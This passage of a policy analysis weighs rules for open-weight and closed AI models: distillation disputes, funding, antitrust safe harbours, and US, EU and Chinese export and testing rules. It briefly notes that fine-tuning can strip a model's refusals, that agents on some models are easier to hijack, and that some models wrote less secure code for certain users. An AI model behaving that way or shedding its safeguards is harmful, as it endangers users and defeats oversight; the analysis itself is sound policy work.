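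The effect of mandatory testing is harder to judge. Forkast argues that Anthropic can easily afford the tests and that small laboratories cannot. Under Amodei's plan, however, a university or start-up with an ordinary model would be exempt. The cost would fall on small developers that catch up with the leaders, as Moonshot did, and Anthropic has most reason to fear competitors of that kind.

Open-weight developers might also face a rule that they could never satisfy. Amodei's fifth principle would let the authorities block a model whose safety and security had not kept pace with its abilities. Anthropic delayed its own training partly to improve protection of the model's weights, but a developer that publishes its weights cannot protect them from theft. If the required standard included such protection, it would ban open release above some level of ability, even though nobody had proposed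 that. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* makes a similar complaint about bills in Congress that would license only low-risk frontier models for open release. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights, so much depends on the drafting.

Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety and labour rules, though he concedes that large chains probably comply more easily. The comparison is less helpful on delay, since a restaurant that opens two months late can still sell the same meals, but a two-month test would use up half of a four-month lead. However, UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of K3's hacking ability a week after its launch, so a basic test need not create the queue that Sacks predicts.

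Axios also quotes an unnamed source close to the administration who says that every three to five months, leading laboratories "or their allies" suggest banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories, so the claim neither confirms nor contradicts Amodei's denial.

### What the letter's signatories sell

Most of the original signatories earn more when models are cheap. Meta was an original signatory, although it had sold Muse Spark as a closed service since April. The longer list that Microsoft later published includes companies that sell their own closed models, among them OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose model is Grok. The signatories warned against leaving "critical technology in the hands of a few providers", a group that included several of them.

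Signing the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model. OpenAI and Google release the weights of gpt-oss and Gemma, but these are weaker than the models they sell. According to Tech Policy Press, Meta was planning in August to publish the weights of its next version, Muse Spark 1.2.

*一份联名信撕裂AI圈* (钟, 2026) reports that Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, asked when Nvidia would open CUDA and when Microsoft would open Windows and Office. Developers responded by listing software that each company has published. Schrittwieser was still right that each company supports openness mainly in markets that don't provide most of its income. The same is true of Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights.

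Revenue is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's signature, since a ban on Chinese models would have removed some of its cheapest competitors. It may have signed because staying out, as Anthropic did, was hurting its reputation more than signing would. Artzi suspects public relations departments were behind some of the signatures. Some signatories, such as Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, sell neither chips nor cloud services.

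The letter's claims about price and control are fairly well supported, regardless of who signed it. Open models cost much less than proprietary ones, and customers of one host can move to another. The claim that open weights make AI safer has weaker support, for the reasons given in the section on added risk.

### Distillation

Closed developers also complain about distillation, in which competitors train their own models on a closed model's answers. Distillation saves the most on hard problems. As an invented example, suppose a weaker model solves a programming task once in 100 attempts, a stronger one solves it every second time, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. A correct solution then takes an average of a million tokens from the weaker model but only 20,000 from the stronger one. A million solutions from the stronger model would take 20 billion tokens, which would cost $1 million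 at Fable 5.1's output price.

That is cheap compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to develop a leading system from scratch, though the developer still has to train a model capable enough to learn from the answers. Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. It also lets them build better models than their chips would otherwise allow, which weakens export controls.

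Closed developers try to block distillation by watching for suspicious accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it said Chinese developers had used to collect Claude's answers. Spreading requests over so many accounts makes each one look more like an ordinary customer's. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had carried out "the largest known distillation attack" against it.

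After K3's launch, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building an internal platform to distil American models on a large scale. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied it. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told 吕's newspaper that K3's gains came mainly from its own new design.

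GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that several researchers also doubted the accusation. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Ball's doubt is more credible because his employer competes with Moonshot and had warned against distillation. Nathan Lambert thinks people overstate distillation's effect and that it matters less as training methods change.

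Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had also been on sale for only about 18 days when K3 launched. That is too little time for its answers to have shaped a model of 2.8 trillion weights from the start, though Moonshot could have added them in the last stage of training or used earlier Claude models. Distillation may well have helped K3, but nothing published so far shows how much.

Deciding which kinds of distillation to forbid is harder. Kratsios said distillation was legitimate when used to make smaller, more efficient models, but called the "large-scale, covert industrial" kind unacceptable. The letter's signatories likewise defend distillation as a normal technique and condemn "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Hardly anyone objects to a developer distilling its own large model into a small one, and hardly anyone defends using thousands of false accounts to collect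 a rival's answers.

A company might instead pay full price under its own name and train on the answers, although the seller's terms forbid it. According to Axios, the administration treats industrial-scale distillation that breaks an American company's terms as theft. The signatories might disagree, because breaking a contract is not usually theft. Advocates of open models also told Axios that a broad definition could restrict independently built models. A model's answers alone may not show whether its developer distilled another model, because the public web now contains a lot of text generated by other models.

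### Who pays for training

Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but training a large model takes expensive chips and electricity. Artzi asks where the money for these will come from, and competition between hosts makes the question harder to answer. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on an open-weight model and earns $0.50 above its running costs per million tokens. It would have to sell 600 trillion tokens to recover the money. At the rate DeepSeek's whole service ran in February 2025, this would take more than two years, and newer models would have replaced the original long before then. Meanwhile, other hosts can sell the same model for less because they paid nothing to train it.

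Chinese developers may get some of their funding from the state. Artzi thinks industrial policy is probably behind the rise of China's open models, but that outsiders probably can't work out how much support each developer gets. The developers also earn money from their own services. Moonshot had more would-be subscribers for K3 than it could serve, and K3's licence makes it harder for others to sell the model in competition with Moonshot.

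Publishing the weights also brings developers help they do not pay for. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, told GZERO Media that a company trying to catch up with an established rival gets "an ecosystem it did not have to build entirely by itself". This help is particularly useful to Chinese developers, who have fewer advanced chips and benefit when others make a model run more efficiently.

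Nvidia's $26 billion would average $5.2 billion a year. That could pay for several leading models, although part of it will go on staff, hardware and programmes for developers. Nvidia can recover the cost by selling chips, so it has less need than Moonshot to charge for a model. It may also prefer to fund models that run best on its chips.

Other companies publish weights to win users and then charge for later models. Meta gave away Llama but kept its later model Muse Spark closed. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", according to Uren. The words "right now" leave open the possibility that Z.ai could change its policy once it has enough users. If the accusations of distillation are true, customers of closed models also indirectly fund part of what open developers release, and that funding would shrink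 if closed developers earned less.

### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

The Manhattan Institute proposes a way to get American developers to release open models regularly. The leading laboratories want to cooperate against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models, but American competition law makes their lawyers cautious. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself but weigh the benefits of most other agreements against the harm to competition. Just Security reports that, because the law is unclear, company lawyers don't let researchers contact their counterparts at rival companies directly about security.

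The laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a legal promise that cooperation of this kind won't expose them to antitrust penalties. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to those that agree to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests for risk. American open releases are now occasional and voluntary, so businesses cannot plan around them. The institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property.

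The useful window for publishing a model's weights after a delay may be very narrow. UK AISI puts the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier at hacking. If the gap is similar for other work, an American laboratory that waited a year to publish would release a weaker model than Chinese developers already give away. Publishing after three months would avoid that problem but leave little time to sell the model without competition. Publishing would also make distillation, which the laboratories want to stop, easier, because anyone with the weights can collect as many of the model's answers as they like without an account.

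*Position* (2025) calls for laws requiring any laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small model distilled from it and trained with the same data and objectives. Researchers could study the small model for faults and apply what they learned to the large one. Because the small model would be much weaker, it would take few sales from the laboratory, but it would also do little to lower prices.

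The Manhattan Institute's bargain also depends on how much laboratories value the safe harbour. According to Lawfare, companies have already collaborated on safety research without one, using publicly released models. A laboratory that can get much of the cooperation it wants this way has little reason to give up months of exclusive sales to get the rest.

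## Government rules on weights and on access

A government can enforce a rule on AI models only against a person or company within its reach. For a model sold as a service, that is the host. Officials can tell the host to add a filter, refuse a customer or shut down, and they can change the instruction later, because every request passes through the host's machines. The June order against Anthropic worked this way and took effect within hours. Officials have the same control over an open-weight model only until its developer publishes the weights. After that, they can make the developer take down its own copy, but copies that other people have downloaded keep working.

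### What law can reach after a release

Governments still have some hold over the businesses that most users of a published model depend on.

| Point of control | What a government can do | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that distribute weights, such as Hugging Face | Order them to remove a model | Copies already downloaded, and sites abroad |
| Cloud hosts | Make them drop a model, check customers or run filters | Hosts in other countries and private machines |
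| Chips | License exports and make data centres check who rents them | Chips already in private hands, and models that fit on a laptop |
| Buyers | Forbid agencies, contractors or regulated firms to use a model | Criminals and everyone else outside the rule |

These controls work best on the largest models. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 must rent servers or pay a host, and both leave records. The controls would achieve little against a model that runs on a gaming card. GLM-5.2 falls between the two. It needs four chips, which a criminal group could easily afford and could rent under a false name if the data centre did not check identities.

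The US Commerce Department moved to require such checks on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the department's new rule extends chip controls from hardware shipments to the rental of computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a China-based company access to more than 12 million points of "total processing performance". An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 points, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek's service used an average of about 1,800 similar chips in February 2025, more than twice that number.

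The rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has if the centre later takes on a Chinese customer above the limit. A government can therefore keep control over chips after they are installed, as it can over a service. But the rule covers Chinese companies, not Chinese models, so an American or Japanese host can run Kimi K3 on as many chips as it likes. The rule may slow the next Chinese model without affecting those already published.

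### The United States: a finding, a framework and two bills

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a study President Biden had requested in his 2023 executive order on AI. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the added risk grew. The British and American tests of 2026 supply much of the evidence on hacking that NTIA lacked, but the evidence on biology is still limited.

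American export law is a poor tool for acting on that evidence because it generally does not cover published information. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with the most computing power, but it did not cover published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 chip rule formally rescinds it.

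Restrictions on Chinese models would need a different legal basis. The Commerce Department can prohibit technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, a power it used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. In principle, it could use the same power to bar American companies from hosting or buying Chinese models. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the main argument for such a ban. It counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to national security.

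The testing framework that the White House issued in August 2026 relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and, Axios reports, takes a hands-off approach to open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". He is right that a voluntary scheme cannot compel Moonshot or Alibaba, but the framework directs attention to proprietary models, whose faults a host can fix, and away from open-weight models, which nobody can recall. The government can test a model even if its developer hasn't joined the framework. CAISI and its British counterpart published their results on K3 four days before the weights came out.

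Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which in general law means a duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Their September draft would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Blocking an open-weight model would do little once it had been published. Overriding state laws could remove rules such as California's SB 53 before federal rules had been shown to work.

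The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Representative Gabe Evans, advanced in Congress on 1 September. The bill aims to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). It would encourage the use of "qualified open models" and require regular public notices about models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a column in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard.

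The notices could be useful if they were specific. CAISI's 2025 finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack gave companies a specific risk to guard against. A general warning that a model comes from China would be less useful to a company running it on its own machines, because the prompts stay in-house.

### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already sets legal duties for open-weight models. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to do four things:

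1. Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
2. Give companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. Have a policy for obeying copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The exemption for open-source models removes the first two duties and, for developers outside the EU, the need to appoint a representative there. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely.

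The European Commission interprets "freely" strictly in its July 2025 guidelines. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or requires separate permission above a certain number of users. This rules out Llama's licence, and the commercial restrictions on Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model would probably disqualify it too.

Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption entirely. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the most heavily trained Chinese models took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Their developers would have to test the models, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft.

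Under the code of practice that the Commission accepts as one way to comply, the duty to protect weights from theft does not prevent a developer from publishing them, because the security measures apply only until the weights are available for download. But the duty to reduce risk applies to the release itself. A developer that relied on classifiers running on its own servers would have difficulty showing that the downloadable version was equally safe.

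Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Recalling published weights would only remove the official download and warn European businesses against using the model.

The Act also places few duties on people who alter a model after release. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is nearly 7 × 10^24 operations. Several hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals and use a tiny fraction of that amount. Criminal law still applies to what people do with the altered model, but the duties meant to prevent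 harm stay with the original developer, who cannot change the altered model.

### China's three tests

China's government has the most direct power over the strongest open-weight models because their developers are Chinese. In July 2026, officials met AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, both open and closed, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE's (2026) summary of Reuters reporting. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that the options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models in China.

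On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of exports that China forbids or licenses. Algorithms joined it in 2020, when the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), from an American law firm, sets out the new entries. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any of three tests:

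1. Training took at least 10^26 operations.
2. The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, which for practical purposes means weights.
3. The model ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training, a developer would need 20,000 such chips running for about 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached that total by 20 October.

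The size test catches more because most large Chinese models use only a few of their experts for each token. Training takes roughly:

operations = 6 × weights used per token × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights and, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion of them for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example, training would take about 2.3 × 10^25 operations, less than a quarter of the first limit. Training a model of the same size that used every weight for every token would take about 5.8 × 10^26 operations on the same number of tokens.

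ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. It expects the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to join them, and notes that a developer could avoid the test by keeping its model just under that size. But Alibaba said in September that it would build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

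The ranking test is the hardest to plan for. The draft refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad, without naming them. According to ChinaTalk, the qualities that count are overall performance, specialised skills, global call volume, safety, training efficiency "or others", so a small, cheap model could qualify because many people use it. A company could also sign a contract when its model ranked twelfth and need a licence by the time it delivered the weights.

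Models can also fall under the draft because of their training data or what they can do. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), a Beijing law firm, explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* that a service model trained on China's "core data" could not be exported. One trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, unless that data was lawfully public or made up no more than 0.1% of the total and met further conditions. These rules would apply even if the data never left China. The Straits Times merges the data rule with the size test, but the two law firms treat them as separate, so on their reading a model could need a licence under either.

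The draft would also require a licence for AI that exceeds certain benchmarks for finding software flaws, and forbid exports of AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. A successor to GLM-5.3 could therefore come under the rules because of its hacking ability, even if it stayed well below 2 trillion parameters.

### Sending weights abroad and selling access

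A company's obligations also depend on how it reaches foreign users. China's commerce ministry says an export happens when restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2026). A foreign customer who sends prompts to machines in China receives only answers, but the American order in June treated that kind of access as an export.

| How the company reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment of a restricted model |
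|---|---|
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| The company's own cloud abroad | An export, with automatic licensing available |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Weights published as open source | An export, with automatic licensing available |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |

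Under these terms, a Chinese developer could publish its weights worldwide more easily than it could sell them privately to one German bank. That makes sense if the ministry mainly wants to protect trade secrets while keeping the influence that open models have won abroad, but less sense as protection against misuse. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, automatic licensing lets an export proceed upon registration, which leaves no obvious time for a safety test.

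Even with an automatic licence, the government would learn of a release before it happened, and officials could presumably withhold the licence. The draft also leaves unclear what counts as open source. If officials applied the strict definition, open-weight models such as K3 would lose the easier route.

The public-domain exclusion exempts weights that a company publishes before the final rule takes effect. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to rush the release of large models. A rule meant partly to prevent dangerous technology from spreading could briefly encourage less careful releases.

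National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) notes that since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, and to register those already under way. The duty covers selling technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of its owner to a foreign company. ChinaTalk connects the last of these to Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed the purchase after a security review. The registration form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suggests may be aimed at open-source releases.

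Registration has not stopped such releases so far. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* cites a 22 October statement from a state broadcaster's account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing. The government wanted to reassure the industry, so two smooth cases within a week do not show how it would treat a model it considered dangerous. The consultation closed on 15 November. Akin still described the scope as unsettled five days later, and the government does not appear to have published a final catalogue since.

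### What a ban could achieve

A government could ban developers from publishing weights or ban buyers from using certain models. An American ban on publishing would apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma, but attackers could still download stronger Chinese models. The ban would also face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 an appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a license to export encryption source code violated free speech, though the court withdrew that decision when it agreed to rehear the case. Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because people can't read them, so the government might win.

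A ban on using Chinese models would protect buyers from faults in the models. The Manhattan Institute points to tests in which several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. That is a good reason for defence contractors and government agencies to choose another supplier. But, as Amodei wrote in July, a ban would not stop criminals from using the models, and the 2026 hacking tests measured the danger of that use.

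A general ban would also be expensive. According to Global Times, open-weight models handled 54% of the tokens on the developer platform Vercel on one day in August, a surge it attributes to several Chinese models. Vercel's customers are not typical, but a ban would force many start-ups to switch to more expensive or weaker models.

### Testing before release

Mandatory testing targets the harm itself and could cover both open and closed models, but the same test result would affect them differently. If a test found that a model could guide a trained biologist through a dangerous step, a closed developer could ask for permission to sell the model behind classifiers and account checks. An open-weight developer would have to show that the model was safe even after someone had removed its refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. The same limit on harm would therefore restrict open models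 more, which open-model companies have reason to fear.

Governments are justified in treating open-weight and closed models differently, because only the developer of a closed model can correct a mistake after release. But a regulator should also weigh marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of models already published, since blocking a model that adds none would prevent almost no harm. Each release raises the level of risk against which later models are compared, so regulators would also need an absolute limit, at least for biology.

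A government can enforce a model-testing law only on developers who want something from that government. The US government could forbid American hosting companies to offer untested models, which would give Moonshot and Z.ai a commercial reason to cooperate, but it could not stop them from publishing the weights in China.

### Releasing in tiers

Under tiered release, a developer first gives a model to vetted defenders, then sells access with safeguards, and publishes the weights last or not at all. Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3 was a small, voluntary version of this. A regulator could instead tie publication to progress, for example by allowing it only after software makers have fixed most of the serious flaws that the model found during the restricted period. That rule would have delayed GLM-5.3 for much longer, since Z.ai and its partners were still keeping secret most of the flaws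 they had found when the company announced the model.

The delay would lose its value once another developer published an equally capable model. Governments therefore could not rely on a tiered system in only one country for longer than the few months by which open models usually trail closed ones. Those months could still help browser makers, but in biology, tiered release would help only if a model could stay in the restricted stage permanently.

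### Supporting domestic open models

Support for domestic models is the easiest policy to pass because it restricts nobody. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or it will cede the worldwide market to China. Public money could pay for filtered training data and worst-case tests, which companies have less reason to fund because rivals could use the results for free. If American models were good enough, ordinary businesses would have less need for Chinese models with weaker safeguards and security.

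Attackers would still choose whichever model worked best for them, so a safer alternative would not reduce misuse of models already published. It might increase the risk if governments, competing for users abroad, pressed developers to release stronger models sooner. The Manhattan Institute's condition that each model pass an independent evaluation would guard against this, provided the evaluators could block a release.

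Of all the rules in force or under discussion, only China's draft would require the developers that now publish the most capable weights to go through licensing. Its easy terms for open source suggest that the ministry does not intend to use licensing to hold back dangerous models. But the ministry also says it wants to work with other countries against the spread of AI and the loss of control over it. Washington could ask Beijing to replace the automatic licence with a real test for models above an agreed level of hacking or biological skill. Beijing would have little reason to agree unless American developers accepted the same test, and the August framework does not require them to.
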